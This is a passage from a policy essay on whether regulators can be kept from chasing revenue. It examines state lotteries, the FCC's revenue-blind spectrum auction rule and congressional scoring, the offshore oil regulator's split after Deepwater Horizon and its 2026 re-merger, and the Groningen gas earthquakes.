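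A government interested only in revenue would have hesitated over this trade. Either legislators misjudged it or had other reasons, such as lobbying by the industry or a wish to draw bettors away from illegal bookmakers. Lottery officials do seem to have understood the threat from private competitors. In Massachusetts, the lottery's revenue gave them a reason to oppose online casinos. While legislators there considered a bill to license such casinos, Goldberg and her lottery staff warned about the roughly $1 billion a year that the lottery earns, according to Athol Daily News (2025).

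### Whether lotteries replaced illegal gambling

Defenders of lotteries reply that people will gamble anyway, and that a state game is safer than a criminal one. The argument was persuasive in the 1960s and 1970s, when legislators believed that only direct state ownership could keep criminals out. Clotfelter and colleagues judged that the state monopoly had worked well in that respect.

The best evidence that lotteries took over existing gambling is the daily numbers game. Illegal versions had long been popular in American cities, and the states copied them, down to the three-digit numbers and the variety of bets, to attract people who already played. By 1987 the state versions made up 37 percent of lottery sales. Some of those players must have switched from illegal operators, though the number can't be determined from sales figures.

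Later growth is harder to explain this way. Sales of daily numbers games barely rose between 1987 and 1997, while sales of scratch-off tickets more than tripled after adjusting for inflation. In the 1998 survey, 55 percent of adults in lottery states had played a lottery in the past year, compared with 27 percent elsewhere, and they spent three times as much per person. That comparison may leave out illegal numbers games, but the gap is large enough to suggest that lotteries created many new gamblers.

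Research on sports betting suggests something similar. Baker and others, as summarised by Coombs and colleagues, found that legal online betting did not reduce people's other gambling spending. People saved less, spent more on credit cards and had more overdrafts. Spending records might not capture bets with illegal bookmakers, so legal betting could have replaced some illegal betting without the research detecting it.

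The goal of displacing illegal games also doesn't justify everything states do in its name. A state can draw customers away from illegal games by offering a legal one with honest draws and reliable payment. It needs some publicity to tell them the game exists, but not slogans urging people to play more often.

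## Whether a law can keep revenue out of a regulator's decision

State lotteries exist to raise money, but the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which auctions the right to use radio frequencies, may not justify its main decisions about what to sell by the money a sale would bring in. Federal law imposes this rule even though one FCC auction, in 2021, raised about $81 billion. The FCC follows the rule at least in its written reasons. However, the rule does not bind Congress, which has repeatedly ordered auctions to help pay for its budgets.

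### From hearings to auctions

Radio *spectrum* is the range of frequencies that carry broadcasts, phone calls, radar and other wireless signals. Two nearby transmitters on the same frequency can interfere with each other, so governments decide who may use which frequencies, and where. In the United States, the FCC licenses companies and state and local governments. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, manages federal agencies' frequencies, including the military's.

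The FCC used to choose between rival applicants at hearings, where each argued in detail why it deserved the licence. These hearings often led to long lawsuits, as Ginsburg (2003) recalled in a federal appeals court ruling, *Ranger Cellular and Miller Communications, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*. In 1981 Congress let the FCC draw winners at random instead, but this was hardly better. According to the Congressional Research Service's *History of the Federal Communications Commission's Spectrum Auction Authority* (2026), screening the entrants once took 20 months, and some winners had "no intention of providing service to the public" and wanted to resell their licences at a large profit.

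Congress authorised auctions in 1993, partly to stop this profiteering. The first auction, in July 1994, sold frequencies for paging services and raised $617 million. By April 1997 winning bids totalled more than $20 billion, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *The FCC Auctions and the Future of Radio Spectrum Management* (1997).

Economists like auctions because the company that can make the most productive use of a licence will usually bid the most for it. Auctions also give companies less reason to lobby for licences, and the proceeds can replace other taxes. Hazlett, Muñoz and Avanzini, in *What Really Matters in Spectrum Allocation*, accept all of this but argue that economists and policymakers pay too much attention to the proceeds. Consumers gain far more from good, cheap phone service than the treasury gains from selling licences.

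A government that cared only about revenue from selling spectrum could make phone service worse. In an invented example, companies will pay 400 − *q* million dollars for each megahertz when the government sells *q* megahertz. Selling 200 megahertz brings in $40 billion, while selling 300 brings in only $30 billion because the price falls. The government would stop at 200, although companies would have valued the next 100 megahertz at $15 billion and might have used them to improve their networks.

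A regulator could also raise more revenue by promising the winner a monopoly, since a company will pay more for a licence if it expects no competitors. Hazlett and Muñoz (2009) make this point in *A welfare analysis of spectrum allocation policies*, which compares mobile phone markets in 28 countries. Rules that favour monopoly raise the value of licences but leave the public worse off, so an auction that the press calls a success may have been bad policy. The comparison does not test the American rule, but it explains why a legislature might want such a rule.

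### What the FCC may not count

The FCC has to find that its licensing decisions serve the "public interest, convenience, and necessity". The U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications § 309* restricts how far it may base that finding on expected auction revenue:

| FCC decision | May expected revenue count? |
|---|---|
| What use to assign a band of frequencies to | No |
| The area and bandwidth that each licence covers | No |
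| How winners pay, such as a lump sum, instalments or royalties | Yes, but not as the only or main reason |
| Who may bid | The rule does not mention it |

The rules in the first two rows cover the decisions in which the pursuit of revenue could do the most harm. They would stop the FCC from taking a band away from satellites, or combining small licences into a huge one, on the ground that phone companies would pay more.

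The rule lets the FCC keep considering consumer demand for wireless services, which it must do to judge whether a band is more useful for phones or for something else. But phone companies bid most for the frequencies their customers will use most, so demand and revenue usually favor the same decision. An official who wanted the revenue could nearly always give demand as the reason.

Under the same section of the law, the FCC must recover for the public "a portion of the value" of the spectrum it licenses. It must therefore try to get a reasonable price, but it is not allowed to choose what to sell based on the price it expects. The proceeds go to the Treasury or to funds that Congress has set up, and the FCC keeps only what it needs to run the auctions. A record sale doesn't enlarge its budget, which probably does as much as the rule to keep revenue out of its decisions.

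### How the rule has worked

In the *Ranger Cellular* case, two companies applied in the late 1980s to enter a random draw for rural phone licences. The FCC never completed the draw for some of these licences. It later dismissed the applications and opened an auction to all bidders. The companies sued, arguing among other things that the FCC had let in newcomers to raise the price.

The FCC wrote in its order that its aim was to promote competition and bring faster service to rural areas, "not to enhance the Federal Treasury". In court, its lawyers added that the revenue rule did not apply at all. Ginsburg agreed, because the provision the companies relied on covers only methods of payment. That provision therefore left the FCC "free to consider revenue enhancement" when deciding who could bid.

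The ruling leaves a large gap in the rule, because letting in more bidders can raise a lot of money. The gap did little harm in this case, since more bidders also made the licence more likely to go to a company that valued it highly. The case also offers some evidence that the rule affects officials' habits. The FCC took care to justify its decision without mentioning revenue, and did not notice until the lawsuit that the provision did not apply.

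The FCC took the same care in July 2026, when it decided how much of the *upper C-band* to auction. Satellite companies use this band, which runs from 3,980 to 4,200 megahertz, to send programmes to television and radio stations. Congress had required the FCC to auction at least 100 megahertz of it. In its *Report and Order, Order of Proposed Modification, and Order on Reconsideration* (2026), the FCC chose 160. In the paragraph that finds this to be in the public interest, it cited the need for mobile spectrum, the satellite companies' ability to manage with less, and the distance from frequencies that aircraft use, but not revenue.

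The FCC was less careful in its press release. On the day of the vote, it announced that selling more than the legal minimum would raise "tens of billions of dollars more for the U.S. Treasury" (FCC, 2026). The announcement shows that officials knew about the money and thought it worth advertising. It does not prove that the FCC broke the law, because an agency can welcome a consequence that played no part in its reasoning. The rule controls which reasons officials may give, and a court reading the order would find reasons that the law allows.

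Some of the FCC's other choices in the same order cost the Treasury money. It rejected requests from several technology companies and trade groups to auction 180 megahertz, which might well have raised more. It also refused requests from AT&T and Verizon to include Alaska, Hawaii and other places outside the contiguous states. Those places depend more heavily on satellites for emergency calls and remote medical care. Small businesses will get discounts of 15 or 25 percent on their winning bids, although such discounts can attract more bidders and push up the price that large companies pay.

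A regulator that gives revenue little weight would likely make these choices. But they are weak evidence that the rule led to them, because the FCC also had to satisfy satellite companies, broadcasters and airlines, and other parts of the law require it to help small businesses.

### How Congress counts the money

When Congress considers a bill, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates how the bill would change federal spending and revenue, usually over ten years. Legislators call this *scoring*. CBO counts expected auction receipts as a reduction in spending. If a bill creates a $30 billion programme and orders auctions that CBO expects to raise $30 billion, the bill appears to cost nothing. If the auctions then raise only $10 billion, the programme continues and the government borrows the other $20 billion.

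This makes spectrum an attractive way to pay for things. Congress created the auctions in a budget law and gave them long extensions in the Balanced Budget Act of 1997, the Deficit Reduction Act of 2005 and a 2012 law that cut taxes. The 2005 act set the amount the Treasury was to receive from auction proceeds at $7.363 billion.

Congress learned early that the revenue estimates could be badly wrong. In early 1997 the FCC was preparing to auction frequencies for "wireless communications services", a category with no settled use. RCR Wireless News' *CBO Reports White House Over Estimated Spectrum Auction Revenues* quotes FCC chairman Reed Hundt, a keen supporter of auctions, warning a month beforehand that "we may be disappointed by the number of bidders". CBO had expected the auction to raise $1.8 billion. It raised about $13 million, according to a letter from the House Commerce Committee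 Democrats.

The Democrats complained that CBO still expected large sums from auctions, although their committee had heard "no convincing testimony" that companies would want the spectrum within five years. They also asked whether scoring encouraged Congress to shift spending between years to make one year's budget look balanced. Congress still passed the Balanced Budget Act, which became law that August and relied on spectrum sales for an estimated $21.4 billion by 2002.

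Scoring also encourages Congress to set deadlines. A sale in year eleven adds nothing to a ten-year score, and a sale that might slip past year ten adds only part of its value. Suppose an auction would raise $20 billion and has an even chance of happening within ten years. An estimator might count $10 billion. If a legal deadline raises the chance to 90 percent, the estimate becomes $18 billion, and Congress can count another $8 billion toward new spending, although the frequencies are worth no more than before.

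In practice the effect can be much smaller. The Congressional Budget Office's *P.L. 119-21, Section 40002, Spectrum Auctions* (2025) attributes $85 billion to the auctions in the 2025 budget law. Letting the FCC hold auctions again until 2034 accounts for $81.3 billion of that, and requiring it to sell particular frequencies by particular dates added only $3.7 billion. Legislators may have set the deadlines mainly because they wanted faster phone networks or worried that the money would not otherwise arrive.

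The deadlines still took a decision about timing away from the FCC. Another provision of the 1993 auction law, as later amended, lets the FCC decide when to hold auctions "notwithstanding any other provision of law", but Congress overrode that provision with a new law in 2025.

Congress sometimes spends the proceeds of a spectrum auction before the auction takes place. It has required the FCC to auction a separate group of frequencies, AWS-3, by a set date so that the proceeds can repay borrowed funds. Gallagher (2026), in *Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Spectrum*, suggests that Congress watch whether the auction starts on time and raises enough. The states that sold bonds against future tobacco payments were in a similar position. An FCC official who wanted to delay the auction would have to explain how the government would repay the loan.

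Congress does not always put revenue first, however. It let the FCC's power to hold auctions lapse in March 2023 and did not restore it for more than two years, giving up or postponing the proceeds. Most members wanted to renew it, but they could not agree on the other provisions of the renewal bills, several of which concerned frequencies that the military uses for radar.

### The C-band and aircraft altimeters

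In its most lucrative auction, which ended in 2021, the FCC sold the lower part of the C-band, from 3.7 to 3.98 gigahertz. Phone companies bid about $81 billion and paid more than $9.7 billion on top of that to move satellite services out of those frequencies.

Aircraft use nearby frequencies, from 4.2 to 4.4 gigahertz, for *radio altimeters*, which measure height by bouncing signals off the ground. Pilots rely on them when landing in poor visibility. Aviation groups warned in 2015 that phone signals could interfere with the altimeters, according to Aero Corner's *FCC Clears the Way for More 5G*. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates air safety, took up the concern, and the dispute escalated after the phone companies had paid. In January 2022 airlines warned of cancellations, AT&T and Verizon delayed switching on new transmitters near airports, and some foreign airlines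 cut flights to the United States.

The FAA restricted some landings and told airlines to fit filters or replace altimeters. The phone companies agreed to limit their signals around certain airports until January 2028. Vertical Aviation International's *FCC builds on lessons learned with adoption of Upper C-band auction plan* reports a widespread view that the first rollout began before anyone had fully dealt with the safety concerns.

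Nothing in the public accounts of the dispute shows that the FCC ignored the FAA to protect the $81 billion from the auction. Settling the dispute beforehand might have lowered the bids, but bidders also pay less when they fear later restrictions. The FCC had left a gap of 220 megahertz between the phone signals and the altimeters. The two agencies disagreed about engineering and coordinated badly, which could have happened without an auction.

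The revenue-blind rule could not have prevented the dispute. It forbids the FCC from basing a decision on revenue but does not require it to wait for the FAA's agreement.

The agencies worked together much more closely on the upper C-band, although the gap between the phone signals and the altimeters' frequencies will shrink to 60 megahertz. Auctioning 180 megahertz, as some companies wanted, would have left 40. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC to Vote on Upper C-band Auction Rules in July* reports that the FAA approved of the plan, saying it keeps the signals within power levels "the FAA has determined are safe for aviation" and limits the height of transmission towers.

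Two days after the FCC's vote, the FAA issued a rule requiring all altimeters to withstand more interference. The retrofit deadlines are 30 December 2030 and 31 October 2034, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Adopts Upper C-Band Transition Order* (2026). The FCC will let phone companies start using the band in the largest markets in December 2030, so some aircraft may keep their older altimeters for nearly four years after that. The FAA had originally proposed giving aircraft with the later deadline only about two extra years.

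In January 2026 the FAA put the cost of new altimeters for airlines and other aircraft owners at $4.5 billion. Ryan (2026), in *FCC Proposes Rebates for Radio Altimeter Upgrades*, reports that the FCC has proposed rebates, funded partly by phone companies, to help these owners pay. Much of this money would in effect come from the Treasury, because phone companies would bid less for their licences. A company that values a licence at $1 billion and expects to pay $100 million in rebates will bid no more than $900 million.

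The auction has put the FAA on a timetable that Congress set partly for budget reasons, but it has also created a way to pay for better safety equipment. Whether passengers benefit overall depends on the retrofits finishing on time and the FAA's power limits proving adequate.

### The 2025 quota and the military's frequencies

The budget law of July 2025 restored the FCC's authority to auction spectrum until September 2034 and set a quota of 800 megahertz to sell, up from the 600 the House originally proposed. The FCC must find 300 megahertz, including at least 100 in the upper C-band, and NTIA must find the other 500 among frequencies that federal agencies now use. The law firm Wiley's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act Passes Restoring FCC Auction Authority* calls the result "more of a math problem than a road map", because Congress set the quantity but left the agencies to work out where most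 of it would come from.

Congress protected two bands from auction, 3.1 to 3.45 gigahertz, which the military uses for radar, and 7.4 to 8.4 gigahertz, which it uses for satellite communications. Phone companies badly want part of the radar band, which other countries already use for mobile service, so Congress probably gave up substantial bids. The net loss may have been smaller because moving the military would also have been expensive. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Spectrum Provisions in P.L. 119-21, the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2026), defence officials said that leaving the band would take decades and cost billions, and the FCC must cancel any auction that raises less than 110 percent of what federal agencies need to move or share.

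Protecting those bands puts more pressure on the rest. The law pays for studies of three others. Air traffic controllers and weather forecasters use one of them, from 2.7 to 2.9 gigahertz, for radar, and the weather radars run almost constantly. The military and other agencies use another, from 4.4 to 4.9 gigahertz, for drones and other purposes. In May 2025 Senator Maria Cantwell asked the defence secretary whether his department could do without access to it. That December the president issued a memorandum ordering NTIA to begin studying both bands immediately.

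The law requires NTIA to aim to maximise net proceeds when it assesses which federal frequencies to give up. The FCC, by contrast, may not cite revenue when it assigns a band to mobile phones, but by then NTIA may have picked the band partly because it would sell well.

The president must change or withdraw any proposal if he judges that national security requires it. This is a real safeguard, and CBO allowed for it in its estimate. But it is weaker than a veto by a body with no interest in the money, because the president signed the budget that relies on the proceeds and is responsible for meeting it.

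In November 2026 the FCC scheduled the upper C-band auction to begin on 27 April 2027 (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Sets Upper C-band Auction Schedule*). Telecompaper's *FCC confirms final timetable for Upper-C band spectrum auction* reports that the FCC aims to finish by the legal deadline of 4 July. Satellite companies and other current users have told the FCC that moving will cost $4.33 billion. NTIA also has to identify its first 200 megahertz by July, and nobody yet knows which agencies will have to give up frequencies.

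CBO expected only $1.9 billion of the $85 billion to arrive by the end of September 2028. If the upper C-band auction raises tens of billions in 2027, as the FCC predicts, much of the money will arrive earlier than CBO expected. That could ease the pressure to sell government frequencies, although the quota would still require those sales.

### What the rule can and cannot block

A rule that bars a regulator from considering revenue works best when revenue is the only reason for a decision. Suppose the FCC wanted to sell a whole spectrum band as one national licence because a monopolist would pay the most. It would have to find another justification, and the law also directs it to avoid "excessive concentration of licenses". A rival company could challenge the decision in court with a good chance of winning.

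The rule does very little when the decision that would raise money can also be defended on other respectable grounds. The FCC could defend selling 160 megahertz of spectrum by pointing to demand for mobile service, whatever its members privately thought of the proceeds. A court cannot easily tell whether such a reason is sincere, and often does not need to, since the decision may be a good one either way.

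The rule also cannot keep revenue out of a decision when Congress has turned a revenue goal into a legal duty. In explaining its choice of 160 megahertz, the FCC noted that it must auction 300 megahertz by 2034 and said it had to be "as aggressive as possible". Congress set that quota in a law designed to meet budget targets, so the FCC could help raise the money by following the quota, without counting revenue as a reason.

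Congress could deal with this by refusing to count auction receipts against the cost of a bill. Legislators could still order an auction, but they could not use it to make new spending look free, at least until they dropped that rule. Congress's ban on fees for export licences is instead meant to prevent the revenue from arising at all.

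## Whether separating the collector from the safety regulator works

Unlike a revenue-blind rule, separation takes revenue collection away from the regulator. The United States tried it in offshore oil after the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing eleven workers and causing the country's largest oil spill. The Netherlands already had a mining regulator when earthquakes caused by gas extraction began to damage thousands of homes in the province of Groningen. In January 2013 the regulator advised the government to cut production, but production rose that year.

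### One agency with three jobs

Until 2010 the Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them and inspected their rigs. The law required it to promote the "expeditious and orderly development" of offshore oil and to protect workers and the environment.

President Obama appointed the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling to investigate the disaster. In its recommendations of January 2011, the commission concluded that "a demand for lease revenues" and industry pressure had often combined to push MMS towards development at the expense of safety.

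The commission's examples show the industry's influence on MMS more than the influence of revenue. Under several administrations, MMS tried to make each company run a documented system for managing safety risks, but the industry opposed the rule, and MMS did not adopt it until after the disaster. MMS also proposed that companies report more of their accidents, but dropped the idea after the companies complained about the cost and the White House budget office agreed with them. Neither rule would have reduced revenue much. The industry also blocked new rules on how to value oil for royalties, even though revenue was supposedly MMS's priority.

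Congress gave up revenue too. A 1995 law waived royalties on new deep-water leases in much of the Gulf for about five years. Carrigan, who disputes much of the usual account of MMS, reports in *Reform in Real Time* that the agency credited this law with record lease sales in 1997 and 1998. The simplest explanation for the law is that Congress wanted more American oil. But companies bid more for leases that carry no royalty, so the government was also partly trading later income for immediate income, which might appeal to a legislator worried about that year's budget.

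MMS also lacked money and expertise. Its budget for leasing and regulating offshore oil shrank or stayed flat for twenty years while deep-water production boomed. The commission traced the immediate causes of the blowout to mistakes by BP, which was drilling the well, and its contractors Halliburton and Transocean. It listed nine decisions that increased the risk, at least seven of which saved time. MMS had approved one of the nine, a plan to set a cement plug 3,000 feet below the sea floor. Engineers with more experience of deep wells might have questioned it.

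A scandal made the revenue explanation look stronger than it was. In 2008 the department's inspector general reported that some MMS employees had accepted gifts from oil companies and had sexual relationships with people in the industry. Those employees did not work in drilling safety but in a programme that took royalties in oil and gas instead of cash. The commission's chief counsel found no evidence that ethical lapses had played a role in the blowout, according to a passage quoted by Bud's Offshore Energy, a blog.

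### The split into three bodies

In May 2010 the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, ordered the department to divide MMS. The Office of Natural Resources Revenue took over collection that October. A year later the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management took over leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) took over inspections and safety rules.

Carrigan argues that the split was largely symbolic. The collector and the safety regulator were already apart, so it mostly gave the revenue division a new name. MMS's revenue staff had worked in Colorado, while most of its offshore engineers and inspectors worked near the Gulf. The two groups worked together so little that auditors complained they did not share the data needed to collect royalties properly.

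This is a good argument about the staff but a weaker one about their leaders. The geography makes it unlikely that inspectors went easy on a rig because they had the royalties in mind. But a director who answers for both revenue and safety can favour revenue even if the inspectors never meet the accountants. The commission also knew that MMS had two distinct divisions, and it still thought that combining their duties in one agency had confused the agency's goals.

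Leasing and safety were much harder to separate. The task force in charge found 49 points at which the two new bureaus would depend on each other. They kept the same computer system and shared an office building in New Orleans, where, one official said, staff could still "walk down the hall" to settle problems with colleagues in the other bureau. Some of this closeness was sensible, since inspectors need to know what the geologists know. But it also limits how much the split could have changed anyone's outlook.

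The timing of the new safety rules is another reason not to give the split much credit. In October 2010 the department tightened its requirements for well design and blowout preventers, and finally made the safety management systems compulsory. The body that issued both rules still handled leasing as well as safety. Within six months, public anger over the spill had brought about changes that MMS had failed to make for years. Congress also approved $29 million in emergency funds, and the administration asked for a further $91 million for the coming year, to be funded partly by higher inspection fees.

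The commission did not think the reorganisation went far enough. It wanted Congress to establish the safety agency in law, with a technically qualified director confirmed by the Senate for a five- or six-year term. The Chemical Safety Board's *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 4* (2016) discusses an earlier American example, the Mine Safety and Health Administration. It belongs to the Labor Department, so its head does not answer to the secretary who leases federal land for mining. BSEE stayed in the Interior Department under the same assistant secretary as the leasing bureau.

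### What the new safety bureau achieved

BSEE was slow to improve. GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2016) found that BSEE still investigated accidents under procedures written before the disaster, although inquiries in 2010 had identified those procedures as a risk. BSEE also had no criteria for choosing between a warning and a fine. After the split, its environmental staff in the field reported to headquarters, so that regional managers could not overrule them in favour of production. In February 2015 BSEE put them back under the regional managers, and GAO could find no analysis behind the change.

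A year later, GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2017) criticised BSEE's leaders for taking too little advice from their staff. They had begun developing inspections aimed at the most dangerous platforms in 2012, but the project had problems in pilot tests. BSEE then did much of what GAO had asked. It issued new procedures for investigations and enforcement in 2017 and 2018, and by 2020 it had analysed the risks of its reporting lines and approved five more environmental posts. GAO removed the restructuring of offshore oversight from its high-risk list in 2021, according to the Energy Workforce & Technology Council's *Offshore Oil and Gas Oversight Removed from GAO High Risk List* (2021).

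BSEE's record on old wells is worse, and it is a useful test because the bureau had no revenue to collect. Companies must plug wells and remove platforms they no longer use. The Oil & Gas Journal (2024), citing a GAO study, reported that more than 2,700 wells and 500 platforms in the Gulf were overdue, over 75 percent of those that had reached the end of their leases or stood idle. That study, *Offshore Oil and Gas* (2024), describes BSEE's citations and orders as essentially warnings and says the bureau rarely went further.

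The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement's Decommissioning Program* includes senior managers' explanation for some of this leniency. They said they had held back national policies on removing old equipment because they feared that enforcement would force many companies into bankruptcy. The attorneys general who asked an Illinois judge to lower Philip Morris's bond had a similar worry, though they stood to lose settlement payments. Separation had removed the revenue from BSEE, but its managers still hesitated to enforce a rule that could ruin the companies they oversaw.

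The department made about 11,980 inspections of oil and gas structures in 2025, or roughly nine for each of the nearly 1,300 structures it oversees, but that count does not measure how thorough the inspections were or how safe the structures are. Offshore oil production reached a record 714 million barrels the same year, according to BSEE (2026). The bureau's spending on environmental enforcement fell from $5.6 million in 2024 to a planned $3.1 million in 2025, according to BSEE's *FY 2026 Budget Justification* (2025). Northey and Stevenson (2026), in *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*, report that BSEE and the leasing bureau had both lost scores of staff.

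Accident figures cannot show whether the split made drilling safer. Between 1996 and 2009, companies reported 79 accidents in the Gulf in which they lost control of a well, or five to six a year. But MMS had never required them to report every uncontrolled release or near miss. Among comparable countries, the United States had the highest reported death rate in offshore drilling but the lowest reported injury rate, which suggests that companies left many injuries unreported. A regulator that requires fuller reports will record more accidents even if drilling has not become more dangerous.

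Disasters are too rare to help. MMS existed for 28 years and oversaw one spill on the scale of Deepwater Horizon. Suppose that the risk never changed and stayed at one such spill in 28 years. The chance of seeing none in the 15 years after the split would then be

e^(−15/28) ≈ 0.59

So even if separation did nothing at all, the odds favoured a clean record.

### The merger of 2026

On 10 July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum ordered the leasing and safety bureaus to merge again as the Marine Minerals Administration. The Interior Department's order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, keeps the revenue office under a different assistant secretary to avoid conflicts of interest over the money. The collector is still separate from the safety regulator, but the officials who sell the leases now share a director with those who inspect the rigs.

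The department argues that having two bureaus duplicated managers and computer systems, and that the safety rules adopted since 2010 remain in force. Jim Noe, an energy lawyer, thinks the merger reflects a long-discussed wish for efficiency rather than pressure from oil companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Shrunken Offshore Energy Regulator Faces an Outsize Challenge* (2026). The merger may have little effect if Carrigan is right that the split changed little.

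The order's argument about the disaster is weaker. It says that reviews blamed the companies' operational failures, "not organizational deficiencies within the former MMS". The commission did blame the companies for the blowout, but it also called for "fundamental reform" of the structure of regulation, which the order omits. The order also says that the merger will advance the administration's "energy dominance" priorities, which could conflict with a slow and careful review of a drilling permit.

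Former investigators of the 2010 failures have warned that the merger could weaken oversight (Stevenson, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*, 2026). Two days before the order, senior Democrats asked GAO to examine the plan (Office of Rep. Jared Huffman, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, 2026). The new director has nine months to decide how the agency will be organised, including who has authority over safety enforcement, so the results will not be known for some time.

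Salazar created the safety bureau with a secretary's order, so Burgum needed only another order to abolish it. Several bills to write the separation into law had failed in Congress. If one had passed, Burgum would have had to persuade Congress to repeal it.

### Groningen

The Groningen gas field, discovered in 1959, is one of the largest in the world. NAM, a joint venture of Shell and ExxonMobil, extracted the gas. The Dutch state owned part of the operation through a state company and also collected taxes and special levies. Over sixty years the state received about €360 billion from the field and the two oil companies about €65 billion. That gave the state some 85 percent of the profits, a far larger fiscal stake than the American government has ever had in offshore oil.

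Extracting gas lowers the pressure in a layer of sandstone about three kilometres underground. The rock slowly compacts under the weight above it, and old faults slip. Researchers had established by 1993 that this could cause earthquakes, but for years the tremors were small. On 16 August 2012, an earthquake of magnitude 3.6 struck near the village of Huizinge. Earthquakes this shallow shake the ground harder than deeper ones of the same magnitude, and the brick houses of Groningen were not built to withstand them.

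The State Supervision of Mines, the Dutch mining regulator, re-examined the earthquake record. Experts had assumed that no earthquake would exceed a magnitude of about 3.9. The regulator's analysts concluded that stronger ones were possible and that the number of earthquakes rose with production. In January 2013 the regulator advised the economic affairs minister, Henk Kamp, to cut production as quickly and as far as realistically possible.

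Kamp published the advice, commissioned more research and put off a decision for about a year. Production rose from 48 billion cubic metres in 2012 to 54 billion in 2013, the most in decades.

| Year | What happened | Gas, in billions of cubic metres |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Huizinge earthquake | 48 produced |
| 2013 | Regulator advised a cut and the minister waited | 54 produced |
| 2014 | Minister set a first limit | 42.5 allowed |
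| 2015 | Highest administrative court lowered the limit | 27 allowed over the next gas year |
| 2018 | Regulator advised a deep cut and the cabinet decided to end extraction | 12 advised |
| 2023 | Extraction stopped on 1 October | – |

### Why the advice did not prevail in 2013

The Dutch regulator could recommend a level of gas production, but the minister set it. He was also responsible for energy supply and for the state's interest in the gas, and the regulator was part of his ministry. Although the Netherlands had formally separated safety from revenue, one minister weighed both. With the chip tariff, one agency grants licences and another collects the duty, but the president similarly weighs both interests.

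Ten billion cubic metres of gas would have sold for €2.6 billion at the 2013 wholesale price of about 26 cents a cubic metre, and the state would have received roughly €2 billion of that. The government was then cutting spending to bring its deficit below the European Union's limit of 3 percent of national income. It also spent its gas income through the ordinary budget, whereas Norway saves its petroleum income in a fund. Missouri's budget officials had worried about the same kind of dependence on revenue, but on a much smaller scale.

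Kamp had other reasons for caution. Most Dutch homes, and many in Belgium and Germany, had boilers that could burn only low-quality gas like Groningen's, so a sudden cut might have left people without heating. The first months of 2013 were also unusually cold, which increased demand. These reasons can explain why he did not halve production at once, but they do less to explain why it rose by an eighth in the year after the warning. In November 2015 the court limited production to 27 billion cubic metres, with more allowed only in a cold year, and Dutch homes still had enough gas for heating.

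The Dutch Safety Board, an independent accident investigator, blamed the way the decisions were made. In February 2015 it found that the ministry, Shell, ExxonMobil and the other parties formed a "closed system", according to Fox Business' *Report says Dutch authorities, energy companies put gas revenues ahead of people's*. Dutch News' *Public safety downplayed for profits in Groningen gas fields* (2015) reports that the board criticised the regulator as not independent enough, and NAM for doing too little research on the effects of extraction. Residents had received "calming messages" and had no part in the decisions. The board recommended a stronger regulator and a say for other ministries, the province and the municipalities, according to NL Times' *Independent oversight key to Groningen gas recommendations* (2015).

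An inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives, which questioned ministers and oil executives under oath, was harsher. *Groningers before Gas*, its February 2023 report, concluded that the interests of the people of Groningen "were ignored on a structural basis" and that the Netherlands owed them a "debt of honour".

Van den Beukel and van Geuns complain in *De vergeten voordelen van Groningen gas* that the inquiry left out the benefits of the gas. The gas funded six decades of public spending, a real benefit that may well justify having opened the field. But that does not show that the last few billion cubic metres in 2013, the only production the regulator had questioned, were worth the risk.

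The same critics offer a partly technical explanation. Extracting each further billion cubic metres of gas released more seismic energy than the last, and NAM and the government overlooked this for too long. Ignorance may therefore explain much of what happened between 1993 and 2012, but not what happened in 2013, when the minister had the regulator's analysis.

It is also hard to blame the oil companies' influence rather than the government's revenue. In the American case, the industry and the Treasury sometimes wanted different things, as when companies resisted royalty rules. In Groningen, the state helped run the business and took most of the profit, earning more than five euros for every euro that went to NAM's owners. NAM therefore had little need to lobby the government.

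### What gave the regulator force

Residents and local authorities challenged the minister's production plans before the Council of State, the highest administrative court. In 2015 it annulled his decision and imposed a lower limit itself. In November 2017 it annulled the next plan too, because the minister had not adequately justified the risk to residents. By then Parliament had changed the Mining Act to make residents' safety an explicit ground for refusing a plan and to let local authorities advise on plans.

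In January 2018 a magnitude 3.4 earthquake struck near the village of Zeerijp. The regulator advised a cut to 12 billion cubic metres, and within two months the cabinet announced that it would end extraction altogether. The regulator still had no veto, but unlike in 2013, a minister who ignored it could expect protests and an angry parliament, followed by defeat in court.

But by 2018, lower gas prices and the earlier cuts had reduced the state's gas income to a small fraction of the 2013 figure. Perhaps the cabinet listened because the state had less income to lose.

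The energy crisis of 2022 tested that suspicion. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the European gas price briefly passed €300 a megawatt-hour, more than ten times its 2013 average. Groningen still held about 450 billion cubic metres of gas, and other governments had reason to want it on the market. The Dutch government limited production to the minimum needed to keep the wells ready for an emergency. It stopped extraction in October 2023, and a law closed the field permanently in April 2024. This is the strongest evidence in either case that a government can keep a restriction when lifting it would bring in a great deal of money. But earthquakes, two critical inquiries and several court rulings over the previous decade had made the restriction politically dangerous to break.

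### What separation needs

| | American safety bureau, 2011–2026 | Dutch mining regulator, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Power to stop the activity | Could refuse a drilling permit, but did not decide where to lease | Could only advise on how much gas to extract |
| Position | Created and abolished by a secretary's order | Inside the ministry responsible for gas |
| Budget | Voted by Congress, with some inspection fees | Part of the ministry's budget |
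| Technical staff | Short of expertise at first | Able to challenge the accepted estimate |
| Outsiders who went to court | Mainly oil companies | Residents and local authorities |

The power to refuse helps only when a regulator knows enough to use it and can survive the consequences of refusing. The Dutch regulator analyzed the problem correctly but had no authority to act. BSEE had more authority, but for years it lacked both the procedures and the will to use all of it.

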